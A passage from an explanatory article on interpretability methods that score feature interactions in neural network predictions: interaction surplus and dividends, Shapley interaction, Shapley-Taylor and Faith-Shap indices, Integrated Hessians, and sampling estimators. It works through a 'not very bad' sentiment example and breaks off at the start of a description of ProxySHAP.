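# Explaining neural network predictions through feature interactions: contextual decomposition, Sampling and Occlusion, Archipelago and related methods

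## What it means for features to interact in a prediction

Feature interaction methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring groups of input features. A feature is one part of the input, such as a word in a sentence, a region of an image, or a column in a table. Feature attribution, the older and simpler approach, scores each feature separately by how far it pushed the output up or down. Group scores are useful because a group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects. In a movie review, "bad" lowers a sentiment classifier's output and "not" does little by itself, yet "not bad" can raise it.

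The basic definitions of feature interaction are older than modern neural networks. Statisticians had long asked whether the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, and game theorists had worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its players. Many methods for explaining neural networks borrow from both fields, treating features as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

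### Why one score per feature can mislead

The exclusive-or function (XOR) shows the problem with only two features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, took a neural network that represents XOR: its output is high when exactly one of the features A and B is on, and low when both are on or both are off. They explained it with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that starts from a reference input x′ (the baseline, here all zeros) and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

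score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The score of feature i is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the line, multiplied by the change in feature i. The scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The input (0,0) is identical to the baseline, so both scores are zero. For the input (1,1), both features changed but the output is the same as at the baseline, so the two scores must sum to zero. Because XOR is symmetric in A and B, the scores must also be equal, so both are zero and the explanation is identical to the one for (0,0).

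The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) shouldn't get the same explanation. At (0,0) neither feature changed the output, while at (1,1) each feature would have raised it alone, but together they cancelled out. Integrated Hessians, a method from Janizek and colleagues, recovers this difference by applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores. Every entry is still zero for (0,0), but for (1,1) each feature gets 5.48 for its own effect and the pair gets −5.48 twice, once in each order.

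Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives evidence that the problem is common beyond toy examples like XOR. Oh trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) on tables of insurance charges, wine quality, California house prices and bike rentals, then computed SHAP values, a popular kind of per-feature score. Oh also compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect among the other features of the same input. Oh labeled a feature "standalone" if the two effects agreed, "amplified" if the other features strengthened its effect, "redundant" if they already supplied much the same effect, "gated" if they switched it off, and "reversed" if they flipped its sign. In 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values, the two features had different labels.

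That is a lot, but it covers only the clear cases, the 812 of 3,360 entries left after Oh dropped features with no relevant effect and features with unstable labels. The study also used random forests, not neural networks. Still, the individual cases are plausible. In a model of medical insurance charges, a single number for "smoker" merges the large effect smoking had on its own with an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

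### Masked inputs and v(S)

Measuring a feature's effect means comparing the network's output with and without that feature. A neural network needs a value in every input slot, so removing a feature requires replacing it with something else.

The target instance is the input whose prediction needs explaining. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "no information", such as a row of padding tokens or a black image. A masked input keeps some features of the target instance and takes the rest from the baseline. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's output on the masked input that keeps exactly the features in S. So v(all) is the prediction, v(none) is the output on the baseline, and n features give 2ⁿ masked inputs. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) first subtracts v(none) from every value, which shifts all the outputs by the same amount and changes no interaction.

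The context of a group is the values of all features outside it. If the group is the last two words of a three-word sentence, the context is the first word, which may have its real value or be a padding token. A main effect is the part of a feature's effect that does not depend on any other feature. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example x₁x₂ + x₃. With a baseline of zeros, x₃ has a main effect equal to its value, while x₁ and x₂ have none because neither changes the output unless the other is present.

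### The statistical definition

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define an interaction between two variables in terms of differences: changing one variable changes the function's value by an amount that depends on the other variable. If there is no such dependence, the function splits into a part that ignores the first variable and a part that ignores the second:

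f(x) = g(all variables except xⱼ) + h(all variables except xₖ)

Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) give the general definition in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*. A group of K variables interacts if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. The interaction's order is the number of variables in it. In one of their examples, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, every pair of variables interacts, but there is no three-way interaction because each term leaves one variable out. Another example, x₁ raised to the power (x₂ + x₃), cannot be split this way, so it has a three-way interaction.

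A group of features can therefore interact only if all its smaller subgroups of two or more also interact. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, f is the sum of one function that does not depend on x₁ and one that does not depend on x₂, and the same sum rules out an interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃. Detection methods rely on this property to build large groups from pairs.

Neural networks easily meet this definition. An example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU is the common activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If this were a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 would change the output by the same amount for every value of x₂. But the output rises from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 0 and stays at 0 when x₂ = −1, so the two features interact. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) explains that in feedforward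 networks, hidden units with nonlinear activations create interactions and later layers carry them to the output. Since a typical hidden unit mixes many inputs, almost any trained network will have interactions among almost all of its features in this strict sense. It is therefore more useful to ask how large each interaction is for a particular prediction than whether it exists.

Sorokina and colleagues stress that interaction is a property of the function, not of how the variables correlate in the data. Friedman and Popescu warn that when some features are highly correlated, even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks. These interactions still matter for explaining the model, because the model computes them, but they can mislead someone who wants to use the model to learn about medicine or housing.

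### The interaction surplus

To put a size on a pairwise interaction, Tsang and colleagues start from calculus. Suppose a model has only two features. Each can take its target value or its baseline value, so there are four possible inputs, the corners of a rectangle:

- a: both features at their target values
- b: feature 1 at baseline, feature 2 at target
- c: feature 1 at target, feature 2 at baseline
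- d: both at baseline

If the sides of the rectangle have lengths h₁ and h₂, the slope of the output in feature 1 is roughly (f(a) − f(b))/h₁ along the edge where feature 2 has its target value, and (f(c) − f(d))/h₁ along the opposite edge. Subtracting the second slope from the first and dividing by h₂ approximates the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which the slope in feature 1 changes with feature 2.

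For a real sentence and a real baseline the rectangle is large and this no longer approximates a derivative. The numerator still means something, however. It is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through the outputs at all four corners. When each feature has only two possible values, every additive function is such a plane, so a nonzero value proves an interaction. Dropping the side lengths leaves the interaction surplus:

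surplus = f(a) − f(b) − f(c) + f(d)

With more than two features, the rest of the input has to be held at something, so the surplus belongs to a context. If the context keeps a set T of other target features and sets the remainder to the baseline, the surplus of features i and j is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

For an idealised XOR with outputs 0 and 1 and the all-zeros baseline, the input (1,1) gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is the cancellation that the per-feature scores did not show.

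The surplus describes one rectangle, not the whole function, so a zero surplus means only that no interaction shows up between the chosen target and baseline. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with baseline (0,0), the target (1,1) gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The features do interact, since the target (1,−1) gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

The size of an interaction also depends on which output is measured. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds of a positive review, starting from 0, and don't interact. The probabilities are about 0.98 with both words, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.50 with neither, so the surplus is −0.28. It comes entirely from the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. Tsang and colleagues avoid this artefact by using the class logit, which is the score before it is converted to a probability.

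Different kinds of logic can produce the same surplus. Oh compares two functions of x₁ and x₂, where each feature is "high" half the time. Missing features are filled in by averaging over background data instead of using one baseline. If the function is "x₁ or x₂ is high" and both are high, the surplus is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If the function is "x₁ and x₂ are both high" and only x₁ is high, the surplus is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The first surplus is negative because either feature would have been enough, and the second because the low x₂ keeps the high x₁ from having an effect. It therefore helps to look at the four outputs behind a surplus when interpreting it.

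### The interaction dividend

For groups of any order, the matching quantity is the interaction dividend: the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. Game theorists know it as the Harsanyi dividend, mathematicians as a Möbius coefficient. One can compute it from the bottom up. Set the dividend of the empty set to v(none). The dividend of a single feature is then v(i) − v(none). For a larger set, take v(S) and subtract the dividends of all its smaller subsets. Writing this out gives an alternating sum over all subsets T of S, including S itself:

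dividend(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair, the formula gives v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none), which is the surplus when every other feature is at the baseline. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) states that, in general, the dividend is the discrete derivative taken in the empty context. For a pair, the discrete derivative is the surplus.

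Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, illustrate higher-order interactions with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that joint effect. They also prove that the dividends of all subsets of S add up to v(S) for each of the 2ⁿ masked inputs, which they regard as guaranteeing faithfulness to the model.

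This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the formula only converts between the 2ⁿ outputs and the 2ⁿ dividends, and the equality would hold even if the outputs were random numbers. Dividends explain a prediction only if a few of them are large and the rest are close to zero, which experiments have to test.

### A running example: "not very bad"

Tsang and colleagues use the phrase "not very bad" to discuss how words depend on one another, and it is short enough to work through completely. Here N, V and B stand for the three words, and a hypothetical sentiment classifier returns positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism. The outputs below are invented, with padding tokens as the baseline.

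| Words kept | v(S) | Interaction dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not (N) | 0 | 0 |
| very (V) | 0 | 0 |
| bad (B) | −4 | −4 |
| not, very (NV) | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad (NB) | 2 | 6 |
| very, bad (VB) | −6 | −2 |
| not, very, bad (NVB) | 1 | 1 |

The single words are immediate, since v(none) is 0. For the pairs:

- NV: 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0
- NB: 2 − 0 − (−4) + 0 = 6
- VB: −6 − 0 − (−4) + 0 = −2

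The dividend of the whole phrase is the output minus every smaller dividend: 1 − (−4) − 6 − (−2) = 1. The dividends sum to v(NVB), as they must by definition: −4 + 6 − 2 + 1 = 1.

"Bad" is negative, "very" lowers the score by 2, and "not" raises it by 6. The remaining unit belongs to the three words together, because "not" raises the score of "very bad" slightly more than that of "bad".

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing up group contribution and interaction surplus. For the pair "not … bad", the group contribution, which is the total change in output due to the group, is v(NB) − v(none) = 2, while the interaction surplus is 6. The group contribution includes the main effect of "bad", −4, and the surplus excludes it. The group contribution therefore indicates whether "not bad" reads as praise, while the surplus measures how strongly "not" acts on "bad".

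Context changes both the surplus of N and B and the contribution of "very bad". When "very" stays in the input, the surplus is v(NVB) − v(NV) − v(VB) + v(V) = 1 − 0 + 6 + 0 = 7, which is the dividend of the pair plus the dividend of the triple. The contribution of "very bad" changes more drastically, reversing its sign. The phrase contributes −6 when the rest of the input is padding, but +1 after "not", where adding it moves the output from v(N) = 0 to v(NVB) = 1. Both values are correct for their contexts.

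### The Shapley value

The best-known way to turn v(S) back into one score per feature is the Shapley value, introduced by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes players joining a group in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player receives the amount by which the group's worth rises when that player joins. The player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders.

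Three words can be added in six orders. "Not" adds nothing when it comes first (two orders) or second, after "very" (one order). When it comes second, after "bad" (one order), it raises the output by 6, from −4 to 2. When it comes last (two orders), it raises the output by 7, from −6 to 1. The average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 6 + 7 + 7)/6, or about 3.33.

Dividends give the same result with less work, because the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. "Not" gets half of 6 and a third of 1, about 3.33. "Very" gets half of −2 and a third of 1, about −0.67. "Bad" gets all of −4, half of 6, half of −2 and a third of 1, about −1.67. The three scores sum to 1, so completeness holds. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) notes that an interaction's weight in a feature's score is inversely proportional to the interaction's order.

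But the interactions cannot be recovered from the Shapley values alone. A model with no interactions, in which "not" always added 3.33, "very" always subtracted 0.67 and "bad" always subtracted 1.67, would have the same Shapley values for this phrase, even though it would treat "not" by itself as positive.

Methods that score groups avoid this loss in different ways, and their scores are often not comparable. ArchAttribute, the scoring half of Tsang and colleagues' method Archipelago, reports the group contribution against the baseline, so it gives "not … bad" a 2. Interaction indices average surpluses over many contexts, so they give the same pair some average of 6 and 7. Contextual decomposition and Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) aim to score a phrase independently of the particular words around it.

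They also differ in how much computation they need. A group contribution takes two model evaluations and a surplus in one context takes four, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, and each pair has 262,144 possible contexts. Janizek and colleagues timed a sampling estimate of one interaction index on a small five-layer network and estimated that, with 500 input features, scoring all pairs for 1,000 inputs would take about 1,000 hours.

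## Interaction indices: averaging the surplus over contexts

In "not very bad", the interaction surplus of "not" and "bad" is 6 when padding replaces "very" and 7 when "very" stays. An interaction index combines such surpluses into one score by taking a weighted average over contexts. The designer of an index must choose the weights and decide how to handle interactions in groups larger than those the explanation scores. For example, an explanation that scores only single words and pairs must either omit the joint effect of three words or include it in the scores of smaller groups.

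Groups of more than two features need a more general surplus. For a group S, in a context that keeps the set T of other target features, it is an alternating sum over all subsets L of S:

surplus(S | T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L)

Here T ∪ L contains every feature in T or L. For a pair, this is the four-output formula from before. When T is empty, it is the interaction dividend of S.

### The Shapley interaction index

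The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed an index for pairs of players in 1972. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave the version for groups of any size an axiomatic basis. With n features, the Shapley interaction index of a group S is

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × surplus(S | T)

where the sum runs over all sets T of features outside S. The factorials look arbitrary, but they come from a simple random process, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe. Fuse the members of S into one artificial player, put all the players in a random order, and compute the surplus in the context of whoever came earlier. This makes every context size equally likely.

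In the running example, "very" comes before the fused player "not … bad" half the time, so the pair's score is the plain average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5. "Very" and "bad" have a surplus of −2 without "not" and −1 with it, so their score is −1.5. "Not" and "very" score 0.5, the average of 0 and 1.

Roubens and Grabisch begin with three axioms. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. The dummy axiom means that a feature whose effect never depends on other features has no interactions. Symmetry means that relabelling the features relabels the scores without changing their values.

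Many indices meet these conditions, so another axiom, a recursive one, narrows the choice to one. It requires the score of a pair to equal the Shapley value of one member when the other is always present, minus that same member's Shapley value when the other is always absent. When "bad" is always present, adding "not" raises the output by 6 or 7, depending on whether "very" was added before it, so the Shapley value of "not" is 6.5. When "bad" is always absent, "not" changes nothing and its Shapley value is 0. The difference is 6.5, as the axiom requires.

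The Shapley interaction index lacks completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. The Shapley values of the three words (3.33, −0.67 and −1.67) sum to 1, the output for the whole phrase. The pair scores add another 5.5, for a total of 6.5. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that the single-feature scores already account for the whole output, so completeness could hold only if all the other scores summed to zero.

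The excess comes from double counting. The dividend of 6 for "not … bad" counts once in the Shapley values, split equally between the two words, and once more in the pair's score. The dividend of 1 for the whole phrase counts once in the Shapley values and half in each of the three pairs, or 2.5 times in all. The total is therefore −4 + 2 × (6 − 2) + 2.5 × 1 = 6.5.

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how strongly two words interact in a typical context. But the scores are not shares of the prediction, so a chart that stacks them as if they were is misleading. The usual fix is to subtract half of each pair's score from the score of each word in the pair. "Not" then gets 3.33 − 3.5 = −0.17, "very" also gets −0.17, "bad" gets −4.17, and everything sums to 1. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, call the corrected scores k-Shapley values, or k-SII, where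 k is the largest order in the explanation.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues make completeness an axiom from the start and drop the recursive axiom. They replace it with a rule about pure interactions. Suppose a model outputs c when every feature in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. In an explanation of order k, any group that is smaller than k and is only part of T must get none of c. Together with linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and completeness, this "interaction distribution" axiom leaves a single index:

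- for groups smaller than k, I(S) = dividend(S)
- for groups of size k, I(S) = (k/n) × Σ surplus(S | T) / C(n−1, |T|)

C(n−1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n−1. The weights again come from a random order of the features, but the pair is not fused. The context of a pair is the set of features that come before both of its members. "Very" comes before both "not" and "bad" in a third of all orders, so the score for "not" and "bad" is ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 7, or about 6.33. "Very bad" gets −1.67 and "not very" gets 0.33. The single words get their dividends, which are 0 for "not", 0 for "very" and −4 for "bad". The six scores sum to 1.

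The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. The scores of groups with fewer than k features correspond to derivatives at the baseline, and the scores of groups with k features account for the remainder.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their index with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, in which each feature is 0 or 1. With all three features on, Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, so the pairs share exactly c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, which is 50% too much in total. The usual repair then takes the excess out of the single features, leaving 1 − c/6 each, so a large enough c makes their main effects look negative. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but with that value the scores would not sum to the output.)

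### Faith-Shap

Shapley values are also the answer to a regression problem. They are the coefficients of the additive function that best fits v(S) over all masked inputs, under a particular set of weights. Tsai and colleagues keep this definition and give the regression more terms. Faith-Shap assigns a score E(T) to every group T of at most k features so as to minimise

Σ μ(S) × ( v(S) − Σ E(T) )²

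The outer sum runs over all sets S, and the inner sum over the groups T inside S. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ). It is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must be exact at the baseline and the target instance, which guarantees completeness.

Among the indices that come from such a regression, Faith-Shap is the only one with linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and completeness. It satisfies neither the recursive axiom nor the interaction distribution axiom. If the model has no interactions above order k, the fit is perfect and every score is a dividend. Otherwise each score is a dividend plus a correction for the larger groups. At order 2 in the running example, each pair receives half of the three-word dividend and each single word loses a sixth of it.

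| Group | Shapley value or Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| very | −0.67 | 0 | −0.17 |
| bad | −1.67 | −4 | −4.17 |
| not, very | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 6.5 | 6.33 | 6.5 |
| very, bad | −1.5 | −1.67 | −1.5 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives "not" a score of −0.17, even though "not" has no effect by itself, because this improves the fit elsewhere. Adding up the Faith-Shap scores inside each masked input predicts the output for each of the six partial phrases with an error of 0.17. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict the output for single words exactly but are off by 0.33 for every pair, so their total squared error is twice as large.

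Faith-Shap matches the repaired Shapley interaction scores here only because the phrase is so short. With a four-word dividend, each pair receives 3/10 of it under Faith-Shap, 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor.

The indices also weight contexts differently, which matters more as inputs get longer. For a pair of words in a 20-word sentence, the context can contain 0 to 18 other words. The Shapley interaction index gives each of these 19 sizes about 5.3% of the weight. Shapley-Taylor gives 10% to the empty context and steadily less to larger ones, down to 0.5% for the full context. Faith-Shap gives the most weight to medium-sized contexts, with 7.5% for nine words and 1.4% each for the empty and full contexts. The Banzhaf interaction index, another common choice, weights every individual context equally, so nearly all its weight falls on contexts of about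 half the sentence.

These differences can reverse a score's sign. Tsai and colleagues describe a task open to 11 people that needs at least two of them. With two or more participants, the payoff is 1 for each person minus 0.1 for each pair, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the payoff. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and then divides the whole payoff among the pairs, so each pair gets +0.1, as if people worked better together. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

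Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote as an example that favours their own index, Shapley-Taylor. With three voters, the output is 1 if at least two are present. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each individual and 1/3 to each pair, which fits the intuition that no one can form a majority alone. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0, because two voters have a surplus of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when the third is present, and these cancel in the average. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and gives each voter 1/3.

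Each example comes from people who were proposing the index that does well on it. Still, they show that a pair's score depends heavily on the choice of index, even when the model is tiny and fully known. A claim that two features "interact negatively" therefore means little without the name of the index and, for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the order.

On real text, the largest scores often reflect interactions that a reader would recognise. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to classify film reviews from their first two sentences. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818.

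### Integrated Hessians

All the indices so far compare outputs on masked inputs, whereas Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, uses the model's derivatives along the path between the baseline x′ and the target x. An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so the method applies Integrated Gradients again to explain that score.

Write φᵢ(x) for the Integrated Gradients score of feature i, which integrates the slope over positions α on the path. To find how much feature j contributed to this score, apply the Integrated Gradients formula again, with φᵢ in place of f and β in place of α:

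Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ(x′ + β(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dβ

The derivative inside the integral takes two steps. Changing xⱼ by a small amount moves a point on the inner path by only α times that amount, which brings in a factor α. Evaluating φᵢ at a point a fraction β of the way to the target shrinks its leading factor to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

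For a feature paired with itself, the leading factor also depends on the variable, so the product rule adds a term:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ

Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. Like Integrated Gradients, it satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores Γᵢⱼ of all ordered pairs, including the self terms Γᵢᵢ, sum to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of feature i.

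Software approximates the integrals with sums over points on the path. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough for approximate completeness, and that about 50 were often enough. Where no single baseline makes sense, their variant Expected Hessians averages over baselines drawn from the training data.

#### Networks with ReLU

The method fails on ReLU networks, which have been very common. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output consists of flat facets that meet at creases. Second derivatives are zero on every facet and undefined at the creases, and software that computes them returns zero everywhere. The network's interactions occur only at the creases, where the slope in one feature jumps as another feature changes.

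The function f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a baseline of (0,0) and a target of (1,1), outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so it has no main effects and a surplus of 1. Because its second derivatives are zero, Integrated Hessians assigns the pair a score of 0 and each feature a self term of about 0.15. These scores sum to 0.31 instead of 1, so completeness also fails.

Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU, after training, with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

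SoftPlus(z) = (1/b) × log(1 + e^(bz))

A larger b makes the curve follow ReLU more closely. The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump around zero whose area is 1 whatever the value of b, so each crease becomes a narrow curved strip that contributes to the integral. In the example above, as b grows, the two cross terms together approach 0.35 and each self term approaches 0.33, which restores the sum to 1.

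A small b smooths the network and makes the integral easier to compute, but it also changes the function. For a one-layer SoftPlus network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of b. They also cite a proof that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus barely affects a network's outputs and first-order attributions. But Integrated Hessians depends on second derivatives, which the swap deliberately makes nonzero. Indices built on masked inputs avoid this problem because they compare outputs at distant points instead of differentiating.

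### Half the product goes to the wrong place

Even after the SoftPlus repair, the pair gets only 0.35 in an example where the surplus is 1. The cause is easier to see in the smooth function f = x₁x₂, again with a baseline of (0,0) and a target of (1,1). The mixed second derivative is 1 and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are ¼ each. In each feature's self term, the second derivative is zero, but the additional first-order term is the double integral of the other feature's value, αβ, which is also ¼. Integrated Hessians therefore assigns half of the product to main effects, although neither feature has any effect without the other.

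*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains this with a framework that extends the interaction dividend from a number to a function. If the baseline is fixed and the target varies, the dividend of a group S is a function of the target, called the synergy function of S. With a zero baseline, the function a + b·x₁² + c·sin(x₂) + d·x₁x₂² splits into a constant a and three synergy functions: b·x₁² for x₁ alone, c·sin(x₂) for x₂ alone, and d·x₁x₂² for the pair. A synergy function depends only on the features in its group, and it is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline value.

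Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function has exactly one such decomposition. A linear method scores a function by adding up its scores for the function's synergies. An index is therefore completely specified by how it divides each synergy among groups.

For gradient-based methods, the rule can depend on the form of the synergy. If a method is linear and behaves continuously under Taylor approximation, its treatment of products of powers, such as x₁³x₂, determines its scores for every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series). For a product in which feature i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents sum to M, Integrated Hessians assigns a share of 2mᵢmⱼ/M² to each pair of features i and j (counting both orders) and a share of mᵢ²/M² to each feature's self term.

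The table shows how each method divides the dividend of a pair and of a triple in an explanation of order 2. The entries for Integrated Hessians apply to plain products such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃.

| Method | Pair dividend: share of each member | Pair dividend: share of the pair | Triple dividend: share of each member | Triple dividend: share of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
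| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose that a method should assign a group's synergy only to that group whenever the explanation includes a term for it. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do this, but Integrated Hessians does not.

The pair's share depends on the exponents, so the ranking of pairs can change, and a user can't correct the scores by doubling them, as they could if the share were always one half. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, Integrated Hessians assigns 98% of the output to x₁ as a self term and 2% to the pair, even though the output is zero whenever x₂ is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this same function to argue for gradients. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, which seems fairer than the equal split of the Shapley value. Gradients do carry information about which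 feature in a product matters more, but Integrated Hessians uses that information to move credit away from the pair.

The proposed fix, augmented Integrated Hessians, computes the synergies of single features and pairs directly from masked inputs and assigns each synergy entirely to the feature or pair that produces it. For x₁x₂, it assigns the full value to the pair. It then applies Integrated Hessians only to the remaining interactions, which involve three or more features. The additional computation is modest. A 20-word sentence requires 211 masked inputs to cover the baseline, every single word and every pair.

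Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best, because different reasonable sets of axioms lead to different methods. They seem right about interactions above the chosen order, since any way of expressing a three-word effect through pairs loses information. Their argument is a weaker defence of reporting x₁x₂ as two main effects and half an interaction, because an explanation of order 2 has a term for that pair.

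### The cost of exact scores

Computing the Shapley interaction, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap index exactly for an input with n features requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. That is 65,536 evaluations for 16 features, about a million for 20 and about 34 million for 25. The same evaluations are used for every group of features, so scoring all the pairs takes no more evaluations than scoring one.

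One shortcut is to drop most of the features. For their text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to pick out a small set of influential words and then computed Shapley-Taylor exactly on those. This filter can discard features that interact. In the XOR example at (1,1), both features have an Integrated Gradients score of zero, so both would be dropped.

Sampling keeps all the features but introduces some error. The early estimators for the Shapley interaction index draw random orders of the features and compute surpluses along them. Each order contributes only to groups whose members are adjacent in it, so for a 20-word sentence it covers 19 of the 190 pairs. Shapley-Taylor can use every pair in every order, but each pair's surplus requires its own model evaluations.

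Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, found a way to use each evaluation for every score. They rearranged the formula for an index so that it sums over masked inputs instead of surpluses:

I(S) = Σ weight(|T|, |T ∩ S|) × ( v(T) − v(none) )

The sum now runs over all sets T. The weight depends only on the size of T and on how many members of S it contains. In the running example, the weight for the Shapley interaction of "not" and "bad" is +½ if T contains both words or neither, and −½ if it contains exactly one. The nonzero outputs are −4 for "bad", 2 for "not bad", −6 for "very bad" and 1 for the whole phrase, so the score is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 6.5. For "very" and "bad", the weights on "not bad" and "very bad" switch signs, so the score is −1.5.

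SHAP-IQ draws random sets T, multiplies each output by its weight, and divides by the probability of drawing that set. When the budget allows, it evaluates all of the smallest and largest sets instead of sampling them. The estimates are correct on average and converge to the true index as the sample grows. The Shapley-Taylor and k-SII estimates also satisfy completeness at every sample size, but the Faith-Shap estimates do not.

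The drawback is that SHAP-IQ's estimates are noisy. A surplus subtracts similar outputs from one another, so large main effects cancel before any averaging, whereas SHAP-IQ weights whole outputs and relies on the cancellation happening across the sample. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) note in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that SHAP-IQ's variance grows with the square of the output's size, and they prove an upper bound that also rises quickly with the order of the interactions.

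Regression gives less noisy estimates. For Faith-Shap, one can sample masked inputs and fit the scores by least squares, and KernelSHAP-IQ does something similar for the Shapley interaction index. However, the sample has to grow with the number of coefficients. A 20-word sentence has 210 coefficients for single words and pairs, and 1,350 if triples are included.

Interaction terms are useful in such a regression even when only Shapley values are needed. *KernelSHAP*, the standard regression estimator, fits an additive function. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves its estimates by adding interaction terms and then converting the result back to one score per feature. *TT-FSI* (2026) computes Faith-Shap faster using tensor trains, which represent a very large table as a chain of small ones.

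The open-source Python library shapiq collects many of these methods. In 2024, Muschalik and colleagues described it as offering seven estimators for interactions, another seven for Shapley values, and exact computation of 18 indices and related quantities. Not every estimator works for every index. SHAP-IQ covers the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor in full but Faith-Shap only for the largest groups, while KernelSHAP-IQ covers only the Shapley interaction index and its repaired form. When Muschalik and colleagues compared estimators, the best one varied by application.

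By 2026, the most accurate estimators no longer worked from the sampled outputs alone. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, first trains a substitute model on them. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Evaluate the network on a random sample of masked inputs.
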